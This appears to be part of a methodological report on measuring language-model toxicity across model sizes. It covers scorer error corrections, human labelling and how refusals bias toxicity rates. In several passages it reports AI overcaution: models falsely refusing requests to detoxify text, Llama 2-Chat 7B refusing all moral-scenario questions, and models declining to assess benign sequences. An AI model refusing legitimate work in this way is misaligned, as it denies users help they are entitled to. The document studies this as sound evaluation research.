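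The ranking of models can also change. Llama 2-Chat 7B and ChatGPT changed order between Meta's test with ToxiGen-RoBERTa and Luong and colleagues' test with Perspective, though again the prompts were not identical.

None of this evidence shows whether a size trend would hold with a different scorer. To find out, researchers would need to run both scorers on the same outputs from base and trained models at several sizes.

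### Why can't results from both scorers form one size trend?

InstructGPT's result at 175 billion parameters can't be used to extend the Llama 2 results to a larger model, because the two tests used different classifiers, prompts and measures. Meta used ToxiGen-RoBERTa with ToxiGen prompts and reported a toxicity rate, which fell by 24.59 percentage points at 70B. OpenAI used Perspective with RealToxicityPrompts and reported an average score, which was 0.003 higher for InstructGPT than for GPT-3 at 175B with no added instruction. Plotting both results would suggest, without good evidence, that preference training stops working somewhere between those sizes.

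Even if both studies had reported toxicity rates, the difference would combine three effects. Let R(model, prompts, scorer) be a toxicity rate. Suppose one study tests model A with RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and Perspective (P), and another tests model B with ToxiGen prompts (TG) and ToxiGen-RoBERTa (T). Then

R(A, RTP, P) − R(B, TG, T) = [R(A, RTP, P) − R(B, RTP, P)] + [R(B, RTP, P) − R(B, TG, P)] + [R(B, TG, P) − R(B, TG, T)]

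The brackets contain the effects of the model, the prompts and the scorer, in that order. The two published rates give only the total. Changing the prompts alone can have a large effect. Llama 2-Chat 7B's average Perspective score nearly doubled when Luong and colleagues switched from ToxiGen prompts to harder ones.

Using both scorers in one study doesn't make their results comparable if each scores a different dataset. *ROBBIE* used Perspective to score 30-token continuations of RealToxicityPrompts and the ToxiGen classifier to score 100-token continuations of other prompts, so the prompts and output length differed as well as the scorer.

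Suppose Perspective detected only rude outputs and ToxiGen-RoBERTa detected only polite prejudice. Their toxicity rates wouldn't be comparable, and neither would the reductions in those rates, because training may reduce rudeness and polite prejudice by different amounts.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Rude outputs, before and after training | 10% → 4% | 10% → 1% |
| Politely prejudiced outputs, before and after training | 10% → 2% | 10% → 6% |
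| Reduction on Perspective | 6 points | 9 points |
| Reduction on ToxiGen-RoBERTa | 8 points | 4 points |

Perspective would show that training helped the large model more, and ToxiGen-RoBERTa would show the opposite. Both results would be correct for the kind of toxicity each classifier detects. Comparing the small model's 6-point reduction on Perspective with the large model's 4-point reduction on ToxiGen-RoBERTa would not show a real trend.

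### Which scorer should a study use?

Perspective suits a study of general rudeness better, because it covers insults, threats and swearing aimed at anyone. It also has more earlier results. Hartmann and colleagues report that it outperformed academic hate speech classifiers in realistic tests but still performed poorly. Perspective is due to close, so it is a bad choice for a project that will need new scores later. Candidates to replace it include guard models and judge models.

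ToxiGen-RoBERTa is better suited than Perspective to studying prejudice without slurs, and its scores won't drift. But it is a poor general measure of toxicity, because the ToxiGen dataset covers only 13 groups and wasn't designed to cover personal insults. Hartvigsen and colleagues deliberately left out groups that have historically held power, such as white and heterosexual people.

Reporting results from both classifiers is the best option for old outputs that researchers can still score with Perspective. They should give the two results separately, since an average would have no clear meaning, and decide in advance which is the main one. Perspective's identity attack score is also worth including because it is closer to ToxiGen-RoBERTa's target than the general toxicity score is.

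A second scorer is especially useful when a developer has used Perspective to filter training data, as Hartmann and colleagues say Google and DeepMind have done. A model trained on that data may do well on Perspective partly because the filter removed the kinds of text Perspective flags but left in prejudice it misses. If only one scorer shows a trend with model size, researchers should have people read a sample of the outputs on which the two scorers disagree, without knowing which model wrote them.

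## How much of a low toxicity rate is classifier error?

When toxic outputs are rare, most of the outputs that a scorer flags may be false alarms. A scorer that wrongly flags one harmless output in 200 will measure a toxicity rate of 0.5% for a model that never writes anything toxic. Such errors can make two very different models look alike, or create a false difference between model sizes if the scorer makes more mistakes on one than another.

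### From the true rate to the observed rate

Sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly toxic outputs that a scorer flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of non-toxic outputs that it leaves unflagged. If p is a model's true toxicity rate, the scorer correctly flags Se × p of all outputs and wrongly flags (1 − Sp) × (1 − p), so

observed rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The table applies this formula to a scorer with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.995.

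| True toxicity rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Observed rate | Share of flagged outputs that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.0% | 0.4% | 16.4% | 98% |
| 1% | 0.80% | 0.50% | 1.30% | 62% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.50% | 0.58% | 14% |

The true rates in the last two rows differ tenfold, but the observed rates differ only 2.2-fold because false alarms add about half a percentage point to both.

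Differences in percentage points are less distorted. If the scorer has the same error rates for two models, the difference between their observed rates is the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.795 here. This factor, called Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that guesses. A scorer with constant error rates therefore shrinks the reduction at every model size by the same proportion and keeps the reductions in the same order.

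Log odds don't have this advantage. Suppose training lowers one model's true rate from 20% to 0.1% and another's from 20% to 1%. Their true reductions in log odds differ by 2.3, but the reductions calculated from the observed rates differ by only 0.8.

ToxiGen-RoBERTa's specificity on Llama 2-Chat must have been higher than 99.5%. At 99.5%, it would have produced about 38 false alarms in 7,590 outputs, but Meta found no flagged outputs from the 7B chat model. That result shows that false alarms were very rare, but it doesn't measure sensitivity. If the classifier catches only half of the toxic outputs, the upper limit on the model's true rate doubles from 0.04% to 0.08%.

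### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the formula for p gives a way to correct the observed rate:

estimated true rate = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for studies that use a language model as a judge. Researchers first estimate sensitivity and specificity by comparing the scorer's labels with human ones. With the values above, an observed rate of 0.58% becomes an estimated true rate of 0.1%.

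The estimate is negative whenever the observed rate is below the scorer's estimated false-alarm rate, 1 − Sp. For example, an observed rate of 0.4% gives an estimate of −0.13%. This can happen if the sample contained unusually few false alarms or if researchers slightly underestimated the specificity.

Researchers often replace negative corrected estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when it uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different scientific reviews are similar. GPT-5.4 wrongly labeled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%) as similar, so the correction turns any observed rate below 3.2% into zero. In a toxicity study, the same step could set the results for several model sizes to zero and recreate the floor effect.

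The correction also can't recover toxic outputs when the scorer flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic check reported no defects in a batch of AI agent outputs where people confirmed 23, so the corrected estimate was no higher than zero.

When the toxicity rate is near zero, small errors in the assumed specificity affect the corrected rate far more than large errors in the assumed sensitivity. The table shows the same observed rate of 0.58% corrected under different assumptions.

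| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.995 | 0.10% |
| 0.70 | 0.995 | 0.11% |
| 0.90 | 0.995 | 0.09% |
| 0.80 | 0.994 | −0.03% |
| 0.80 | 0.996 | 0.23% |

The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use explains why:

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here q is the observed rate among n scored outputs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of non-toxic and toxic outputs that people labelled to measure the scorer's accuracy. When p is close to zero, multiplying by p² makes the sensitivity term negligible, while multiplying by (1 − p)² barely changes the specificity term. With 10,000 scored outputs, 1,000 labelled non-toxic outputs and 100 labelled toxic ones, the 95% margin around an estimate of 0.1% is about 0.6 percentage points, and uncertainty about specificity accounts for 90% of the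 estimate's variance.

Scoring more outputs hardly helps. Measuring the classifier's specificity to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 19,000 labelled non-toxic outputs. If people instead labelled 19,000 randomly chosen outputs, they could estimate a true toxicity rate of 0.1% to within about 0.05 percentage points without using the classifier.

Lee and colleagues derive when the correction gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. Under their formula, human labels alone are more precise for the example scorer whenever the true rate is below about 1%, even with unlimited scored outputs. The correction is therefore more useful for base models, with toxicity rates near 20%, than for preference-trained models, with rates near zero.

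### When error rates differ between model sizes

The correction can make a comparison worse if the scorer's error rates differ between models. Suppose a small and a large model both have a true toxicity rate of 0.5%. The scorer's sensitivity is 80% for both, but its specificity is 99.8% for the small model's outputs and 99.2% for the large model's. The observed rates are 0.60% and 1.20%, so the large model looks twice as toxic. If researchers measure the scorer's error rates on the small model's outputs and use them to correct both figures, they get 0.50% and 1.25%, and the large model looks two and a half times as toxic.

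Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, separates the observed difference between two systems into parts. In terms of toxicity, the large model's observed rate minus the small model's is

J × (true difference) + (difference in sensitivity) × p + (difference in false-alarm rate) × (1 − p)

where J is Youden's index for the small model and p is the large model's true rate. When p is near zero, almost the whole difference in false-alarm rates appears as a difference in toxicity.

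Larger models could cause more false alarms if they discuss identity groups or quote prejudice more often. They may also express prejudice more subtly, in which case the scorer would miss a larger share of it and make them look less toxic than they are. These are hypotheses, because published toxicity studies don't seem to have measured a scorer's errors at several sizes of the same model.

There is evidence of a similar effect in programming. Li compared three judge models' verdicts with software test results for 35 coding agents on 250 tasks. The judges accepted a larger share of failed solutions from more capable agents, even after Li accounted for which tasks the agents had failed. Correcting the judges' verdicts on new agents with error rates measured on older ones raised the average error in the comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The study is observational, and the tests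 can be wrong. If the pattern holds for toxicity, scorers would miss a larger share of the toxic text written by more capable models.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the judge Mistral Large had a Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) of 0.38 on biology answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B. Using the same error rates for both models could lead researchers to conclude confidently that the less accurate model was better. Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's index for each model. For rare toxic outputs, researchers should also report specificity, because a judge can have the same index on two models but different false-alarm rates. For example, a sensitivity of 0.800 with a specificity of 0.998 gives the same index as 0.806 with 0.992.

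### Human ratings after strong detoxification

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* also uses human ratings to show how often Perspective's high scores are false alarms once a model has become much less toxic. The DeepMind paper tested three ways of making a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic: removing training documents with high Perspective scores, rejecting toxic outputs with a separate classifier, and steering the model's internal calculations away from toxic text. Together, they lowered the probability of at least one toxic output in 25 from 87% to 8% on toxic prompts and from 44% to 1% on non-toxic ones.

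The team then had people rate 300 outputs from each version of the model. At least three raters read each prompt and its continuation and judged whether the continuation added to the toxicity, choosing "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" or "not sure". The team discarded the "not sure" ratings, counted both toxic labels as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and averaged the scores.

The ratings confirmed that the methods worked, since average toxicity fell on both the human ratings and Perspective's scores. But after strong detoxification, most of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75 were not toxic according to the raters. The false alarms included a description of a spiced beer, which scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass lessons, which scored 0.95. (For the most heavily detoxified version, the raters saw only three outputs with scores this high.)

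False alarms make up a larger share of flagged outputs whenever the true toxicity rate falls, so this result doesn't prove that Perspective's specificity changed. To test that, researchers would need to compare how often Perspective flagged outputs that people considered non-toxic, before and after detoxification.

The same problem affects the study's best-known example. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's flagged outputs and in 30.2% of those from a model trained on heavily filtered text. Its share could have risen only because other flagged outputs became rarer. When one of the researchers read 50 of the outputs, 32% seemed to be false alarms, 34% were toxic and the rest were unclear.

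### Identity terms, dialect and German

Perspective has well-documented biases that could affect a size comparison if models of different sizes write different kinds of text. Hartmann and colleagues report that it flags LGBTQ+ content, reclaimed slurs and African-American English too often, which lowers its specificity. It also misses some implicit hatred, which lowers its sensitivity.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* shows how a classifier's dialect bias can carry over to its scores for model outputs. Among tweets in African-American English, 27.9% scored above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 15.4% of tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans. With these tweets as prompts, the standard model's toxicity probability was 72% for the first group and 59% for the second. Human raters gave the two sets of outputs nearly the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10, but they rated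 only 100 outputs per group, so a modest difference could still exist.

Perspective also gives German text unusually high scores. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and their English machine translations. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. Translation alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because Italian tweets scored slightly higher after translation. Nogara and colleagues estimate that a moderator who relied on Perspective would remove four times as many tweets in German as in English translation.

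This bias could distort a comparison of multilingual models. If a small model often answered German prompts in English and a larger one answered in German, the larger model could look more toxic just because it replied in the user's language. To check for this, researchers can record the language of each answer and compare the models within one language.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

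Prediction-powered inference, a method introduced in 2023, combines a small set of human labels with a much larger set of scorer labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a formula that, for toxicity rates, becomes

estimated true rate = human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (scorer's rate in the unlabelled outputs − scorer's rate in the labelled sample)

The constant λ sets how much weight the estimate gives to the scorer's labels. Suppose people label 1,000 randomly chosen outputs and find that 1.1% are toxic, while the scorer flags 1.5% of the same outputs. The scorer flags only 1.3% of the model's other 10,000 outputs, so the labelled sample was probably a little more toxic than the rest. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 1.1 + (1.3 − 1.5) = 0.9%. For any fixed λ, the estimate is correct on average even if the scorer is biased.

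Prediction-powered inference and the Rogan–Gladen correction rely on different assumptions. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it works even if the share of toxic text differs between the labelled outputs and the outputs being tested, provided the scorer's error rates stay the same. In Fiedler's simulations, where error rates differed between models, a Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for every model could be less accurate than no correction, while a refined version of prediction-powered inference remained reliable.

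Prediction-powered inference is the safer choice for comparing model sizes. Researchers can have people label a random sample of each model's outputs, which accounts for any difference in the scorer's errors between models. The Rogan–Gladen correction can also use separate error rates for each model, but estimating each rate precisely takes many labels.

However, neither method helps much if the scorer is weak. According to Li, prediction-powered inference can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the scorer's labels and the human ones. With the example scorer, 1,000 human labels would be as useful as about 3,800 at a true rate of 10% and 2,000 at 1%, but only about 1,100 at 0.1%. In Li's comparisons of coding agents, adding the judge's verdicts to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the interval by only 5%.

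### Which outputs should people label?

If the true rate is 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 outputs contains about one toxic output. Researchers can find more by grouping outputs by classifier score and labelling a larger share of the high-scoring groups. They then weight the results to represent the full set. The DeepMind team did this in 2021 because random samples from their detoxified models would have contained very few high-scoring outputs.

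The following example, with invented numbers, uses 1,000 labels for a model with 10,000 outputs.

| Score | Outputs | Labelled | Toxic among labelled | Estimated toxic in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 900 | 300 | 6 | 18 |
| Below 0.1 | 9,000 | 600 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated toxicity rate is 78 in 10,000, or 0.78%. People found 66 toxic outputs, whereas a random sample of 1,000 would probably have contained about eight.

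Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lowest-scoring group. Finding no toxic outputs among 600 is still consistent with a rate of up to 0.5%, which would mean 45 more toxic outputs in that group. Labelling only the flagged outputs would show how many were false alarms, but not how much toxic text the scorer missed. Researchers can search the lowest group more efficiently with a second scorer, for example by labelling more of the outputs that Perspective scores low but ToxiGen-RoBERTa flags. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the term "active testing" for the general practice of choosing test examples unevenly.

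Including more high-scoring outputs may also make the human labels more accurate, because people miss more of the cases they are looking for when those cases are rare (Epping and Caplin, 2026, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*). In an experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and Caplin varied the proportion of positive cases among practice cases with known answers. They recommend adjusting that proportion and asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. Their labellers looked for abnormal blood cells, so the benefit for toxicity ratings is plausible but untested.

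Seeing more toxic text is harder on the raters, though. The DeepMind team limited outputs scoring above 0.5 to 30% of each sample, but 62% of raters still said the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

Raters also need clear rules for difficult cases. The DeepMind raters agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement. They were unsure whether quoting toxic text to disagree with it should count as toxic. If larger models quote more often, an unclear rule could create a size trend in the human labels too. Researchers should settle these rules before labelling, apply the same sampling plan to every base and trained model, and hide both the model's name and the scorer's result from the raters.

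## Should a refusal count as a non-toxic answer?

A refusal should count as non-toxic if researchers want to know how much toxic text users see, but not if they want to know how toxic a model's answers are when it doesn't refuse. Most toxicity tests report a single rate for both questions. If a small model refuses more often than a large one, the large model can have a higher toxicity rate even though its answers are less toxic.

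### Scoring rules that reward refusals

When Google tested GLaM, a language model it described in 2021, it gave empty continuations a toxicity score of 0. An empty output isn't quite a refusal, but it has the same effect on the toxicity rate, because it adds to the number of outputs without any chance of being toxic. (Falcon's short answers had a weaker version of this advantage in Meta's human evaluation.)

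Judge models can reward refusals more directly. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, gave 520 harmful instructions to several versions of Llama 3 8B. A judge model scored each response from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful). Of 998 responses that a separate check classified as refusals, 96.3% scored 1. This is expected because the judge's instructions define a score of 1 as declining the request or steering the conversation towards something acceptable.

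A rule like this can give the same score to models that have hardly been compared. In *TriEval* (2026), four models from four developers refused every adversarial prompt in the toxicity test, and each refusal scored 0.05. *TriEval* concludes that refusing such prompts is standard behaviour after instruction tuning and RLHF, regardless of model size. That may be right, but the test doesn't measure how toxic the models are when they answer.

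Some studies treat refusals differently from task to task, which is reasonable because a refusal can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) counted refusals as correct in a test about disinformation and removed them from three tests of knowledge. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 40 safety and security tests, accepts "I don't know" as a good answer in tests for invented facts but counts it as a failure in tests for excessive refusal.

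### Separating refusals from toxic answers

Let A be the share of outputs that answer the prompt, t the answered-only toxicity rate, and r the share of refusals that the scorer labels toxic. The overall toxicity rate is

overall rate = A × t + (1 − A) × r

If no refusals are labelled toxic, r is zero and the overall rate is simply A × t. The following example uses invented numbers.

| | Small model | Large model |
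|---|---|---|
| Share answered | 50% | 90% |
| Answered-only toxicity rate | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Overall toxicity rate | 2.00% | 2.25% |

The large model's answers are toxic less often, but its toxicity rate over all prompts is higher because it answers 1.8 times as many of them. Its rate among answered prompts is 0.625 times the small model's, and 1.8 × 0.625 = 1.125, so its rate over all prompts is 12.5% higher.

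Which model shows the larger reduction from training can also depend on which rate is used. Suppose both base models answer every prompt and have a toxicity rate of 20%. Training then reduces the overall rate by 18 points in the small model and 17.75 in the large one, but it reduces the answered-only rate by 16 points in the small model and 17.5 in the large one.

Even the assumption that refusals are never labelled toxic can affect which model ranks better. The scorer might wrongly flag a refusal that repeats part of a hateful request. If it flagged 1% of refusals, the overall rates would become 2.5% for the small model and 2.35% for the large one, and the large model would look better again.

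Zhang and colleagues' figures show a similar pattern in real outputs, although they concern harmful instructions, not toxicity. The team compared the pretrained Llama 3 8B with three versions trained to respond safely. One was trained on fixed refusal sentences, another on responses from Meta's instruction-tuned model, and the third on responses that explained why a request was harmful. A judge recorded whether each response refused and, if it didn't, whether it contained specific harmful details. The last column is calculated from the other two.

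| Version of Llama 3 8B | Refusals out of 520 | Harmful details, all prompts | Harmful details, answered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 224 | 27.5% | 48% |
| Trained on fixed refusals | 315 | 23.5% | 60% |
| Trained on Meta's model's responses | 331 | 21.9% | 60% |
| Trained on explanations | 352 | 20.8% | 64% |

As refusals increased, the overall rate fell and the answered-only rate rose. Between the first and last rows, the number of responses with harmful details fell by about 35, while the number of answers without them fell by about 93. The answered-only rate rose because a larger share of the harmless answers disappeared, so the rise doesn't mean that training made the answers more dangerous.

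The judge also counted 224 refusals from the pretrained model, which had received no safety training. It was instructed to count any response that didn't provide the requested content as a refusal, so an off-topic response would have counted even though the model hadn't declined anything.

Excluding refusals also raises the upper limit on a measured toxicity rate of zero, because fewer outputs remain. For Llama 2-Chat 7B, the upper limit of 0.04% on ToxiGen prompts is based on all of its outputs. If half of them were refusals, the upper limit for its answers alone would be 0.08%.

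### Do refusal rates depend on model size?

The clearest evidence that refusal rates vary with model size comes from the Llama 2 family. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked models 414 multiple-choice survey questions about public issues, each ten times with the options in a different order. They counted a response as a refusal if the model chose the option "Refused" or declined to answer. Llama 2-Chat refused over 50% of the time at 7B and less than 10% at 70B. The 7B model also refused every question about moral scenarios in MMLU, a standard test of knowledge and reasoning.

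These results are close to the shares answered in the example above, so a difference of that size is realistic. But they come from survey questions rather than toxicity prompts, and the models are from 2023. Meta's published ToxiGen results don't show how many of the chat models' non-toxic outputs were refusals.

More recent studies provide little support for a general trend. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) is the closest to toxicity testing because it had nine models rewrite hateful or offensive text without the toxicity. Refusing is a mistake in this test, since the request is to remove the toxicity. The paper reports that false refusals were largely independent of model size. On one dataset, the rates ranged from 3.7% for Mixtral to 20.1% for Gemma 3 27B. On another, which contained many more names of social groups, Mixtral refused 32.5% of the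 time. A model's refusal rate can therefore depend heavily on the text used in the test.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) also found no effect of parameter count on refusals of its politically sensitive prompts. Llama 8B was the most likely to refuse completely, and OLMo 7B, which is almost the same size, was the most likely to comply. The paper attributes such differences to developers' safety methods.

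Comparisons across developers can hide a trend within each model family because safety training differs so much. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 complied with about 70% of requests in a benchmark of harmful requests. It adds that such differences between instruction-tuned models are hard to explain because training data and methods are undisclosed.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* used a phrase search to count refusals by two sizes of Llama. Before any extra training, the search found 947 refusals by the 8B model and 902 by the 70B model across four datasets. The 8B model refused more often on medical questions, and the 70B model refused more often on questions about common misconceptions. Any size trend in refusals may therefore depend on the model family and the subject of the prompts. Researchers need to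 measure refusals on the same prompts they use to measure toxicity.

### Chat templates and plain continuation

The format of a prompt can also change how often a preference-trained model refuses. Developers usually train these models with a chat template, a fixed layout that marks where the user's message begins and ends and where the model's answer should start. In a toxicity test, researchers can include the template or give the model only the prompt text.

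For example, without the template, the model receives the unfinished sentence "The trouble with my neighbours is that they" as plain text, and the most probable next words are the rest of the sentence. With the template, it receives the same words as a message from a user, so it may complete the sentence, ask what the user means, offer advice about neighbours or decline to criticise them.

A chat template should usually make refusals more likely, because the model learned to refuse in answers that followed the template's markers. This is a prediction from how developers train the models, and published toxicity studies don't seem to have measured the effect at several sizes. The effect could differ between sizes if one model refuses only with the template while another also refuses in plain text.

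The format matters especially when researchers compare a trained model with its base model, which normally receives plain text. If B is the base model's toxicity rate and P is the trained model's rate in each format, then

B − P(template) = [B − P(plain)] + [P(plain) − P(template)]

The first bracket is the effect of training when the format stays the same, and the second is the effect of adding the template. Chatbot users benefit from both, so the total is a fair measure of the product. But a researcher who wants to know how training changed the model's continuations needs the first bracket alone.

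The wording of a prompt can change how often models refuse even when the format stays the same. Wang and colleagues changed only the general instruction before each survey question. Models generally refused less when told to answer with a single letter than when simply told to choose an option. Llama 2-Chat 7B was an exception, since it didn't refuse most often with the loosest instruction. A change in wording can therefore affect models of different sizes in the same family differently.

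Some multiple-choice tests can miss refusals completely because the model never writes an answer. These tests take the option letter with the highest next-token probability as the model's choice. Wang and colleagues found that this choice differed from the written answer 66.2% of the time for Llama 2-Chat 7B and 13.3% of the time for the 70B version, partly because of refusals.

### Three ways to treat refusals

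One approach counts refusals as successes. Its main advantage is that it measures what users see. If someone asks a model to insult a colleague and it declines, no toxic text reaches anyone, and declining is probably what the developer intended. Keeping refusals in the total also scores every model on the same prompts. Models with different refusal rates answer different sets of prompts, so Zhang and colleagues kept all 520 prompts in their calculation.

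Counting refusals as non-toxic lets a model get a perfect score by refusing everything. Developers could lower the toxicity rate by making the model less useful, particularly for people who write about prejudice or moderate hateful posts. Counting refusals this way also makes trends across model sizes ambiguous, since a lower toxicity rate in a small model could mean better answers or more refusals.

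Excluding refusals removes this ambiguity because the toxicity rate then measures only how often answers are toxic. A refusal gives no direct evidence of whether the model's answer would have been toxic. This approach suits a company that plans to use the model for tasks it rarely refuses. But it gives models no credit for declining abusive requests, and it compares them on different prompts when they refuse different ones.

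Reporting refusals separately means giving the share of prompts the model answered and the toxicity rate among those answers, along with the overall toxicity rate. Readers can then see whether a difference between model sizes comes from the number of answers or their content. A possible objection is that three numbers don't produce a single ranking. In the example above, the small model exposes users to slightly less toxic text overall, but the large model's answers are less often toxic, so choosing between them requires a judgement about which matters more.

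That objection is weaker than the problems with the other two approaches. Researchers who report a single number make the same judgement without showing it. Separate reporting also takes almost no extra work once researchers have identified the refusals, and readers who prefer either of the other approaches can still find the number they want. It doesn't solve the problem of selection, because the answered-only rate depends on which prompts each model answered.

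### Why does excluding refusals introduce selection?

Models are more likely to refuse provocative prompts, which are also the prompts most likely to produce toxic answers. Excluding refusals can therefore give a model that refuses often an easier test.

Suppose half the prompts are mild and half are provocative. Two models would each give toxic answers to 1% of the mild prompts and 9% of the provocative ones if they answered everything. The first model does answer everything, so 5% of its answers are toxic. The second refuses every provocative prompt, so 1% of its answers are toxic. The second model looks one-fifth as toxic as the first, although both would give toxic answers equally often if they answered the same prompts.

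*BioFirewall* (2026) reports uneven refusals in a different field. The paper tested whether models could screen biological sequences for danger, using 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to assess 71 of the toxin stand-ins but only 18 of the harmless sequences. As a result, toxin stand-ins made up 26% of the sequences it assessed, down from half of the original set. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 toxin stand-ins and 37 harmless sequences, so stand-ins made up 41% of its assessed set. The two models' error rates are therefore based on different mixtures of sequences.

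Training can also change which responses are scored. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, training a 70B Llama to sound warmer reduced the number of refusals that a phrase search found on medical questions from 633 to 50. The researchers excluded refusals, so the scores before and after training covered different sets of responses.

The same problem can greatly exaggerate a reduction in toxicity. For example, a base model might answer every prompt and be toxic on 5% of the mild ones and 35% of the provocative ones, or 20% overall. The trained model might answer only the mild prompts and be toxic on 1% of them. Subtracting the two rates gives a reduction of 19 points, but on the prompts both models answered, the reduction is only 4 points.

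If we compare two models only on the prompts that both answered, a difference in their toxicity rates can't come from one model having answered easier prompts. In the example with two equally toxic models, both have a rate of 1% on the mild prompts, so the false difference disappears.

But the result then applies only to prompts that the more cautious model answered. If the other model were toxic on 20% of the provocative prompts instead of 9%, the comparison would still show a tie at 1%. The comparison also uses fewer prompts. If one model answers 50% of them and the other 90%, the shared set is between 40% and 50% of the prompts. Adding a third model can shrink this set further and change the published rates of the first two, even though their outputs haven't changed.

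When a prompt is sampled repeatedly, a model may refuse it in seven outputs out of ten and answer it in the other three. Researchers then have to decide how many answers make a prompt "answered". Averaging toxicity across the answers to each shared prompt gives every prompt equal weight, but those answers may still not be typical of what the model could have written.

The data give only a range for the toxicity rate a model would have had if it had answered every prompt, because we can't calculate what it would have written instead of refusing. In the first example, the small model's rate could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the missing answers were toxic, to 52%, if all of them were. The large model's rate could be anywhere from 2.25% to 12.25%. Both extremes are implausible, but the ranges overlap so much that any claim about the models' underlying toxicity depends on assumptions about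 the refused prompts.

### How reliably can refusals be detected?

Researchers usually detect refusals by searching for typical phrases, training a classifier or asking a judge model. Phrase matching takes little compute and is repeatable, but it misses some refusals and flags some answers that aren't refusals. The phrase list in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* includes "I cannot", "as an AI" and "I do not have". A search for "I cannot" would also match "I cannot stand those people", so a hostile answer could be counted as a refusal and left out of the toxicity rate.

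Phrase lists also go out of date. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and studied how they refused. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, compared with 0–4% for those released by early 2026. Using a list that relied on "I'm sorry" would make it look as if refusals had almost disappeared.

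The same mistake could create a size trend. Li and colleagues found apologies in 14% of refusals by Qwen3 8B and 61% of those by Qwen3 32B. If the two invented models from the earlier example apologised at those rates, a researcher who searched only for apologies in 1,000 outputs from each would miss 430 of the small model's 500 refusals and 39 of the large model's 100. Counting the missed refusals as answers would give answered-only rates of 2.2% for the small model and 2.4% for the large one, instead of 4% and 2.5%. Searching for more phrases would catch more refusals, but about 10% of those that Li and colleagues studied contained no direct statement that the model wouldn't do what the user had asked.

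Trained classifiers can recognise more varied wording. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) compared a fine-tuned BERT classifier with a set of rules on responses to prompts designed to draw out toxic statements. The researchers checked 100 responses that the classifier had labelled as refusals and the rules had not, and 98 were refusals. The rules therefore missed real refusals, but this check did not measure what share they missed or how many the classifier also missed.

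Wang and colleagues compared several methods for determining from a model's response to a survey question which option it had chosen or whether it had refused.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 55% |
| Mistral 7B as a judge, no examples | 35% |
| Mistral 7B as a judge, four examples | 72% |
| Mistral 7B fine-tuned on 80 labelled responses | 96% |
| Mistral 7B fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled responses | 99% |

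The same small model went from worst to best after training on labelled responses. These figures include mistakes about which option the model chose, so they aren't error rates for refusals alone. The test responses also came from the same models as the training responses, and the classifier might be less accurate on responses from a model with a different style.

Stronger judge models need less preparation. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge whether each response complied fully, partly or not at all. It agreed with the human labels on 95 of 100 responses, which is consistent with a true accuracy of roughly 89% to 98%. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed closely with GPT-5.5 when given the same instructions (kappa = 0.87).

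A judge model or a classifier trained on responses from every model in the comparison is therefore better than a phrase list. Researchers should still check its errors separately at each model size, since missing a refusal lowers the answered-only rate and mistaking an answer for a refusal can exclude a toxic one. They should also run the toxicity scorer on outputs classified as refusals. Lyu and Rahmani (2026) used a fixed list of patterns in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* and warn that the resulting refusal rates don't establish whether the content of a response is safe.

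### Partial refusals and blocked outputs

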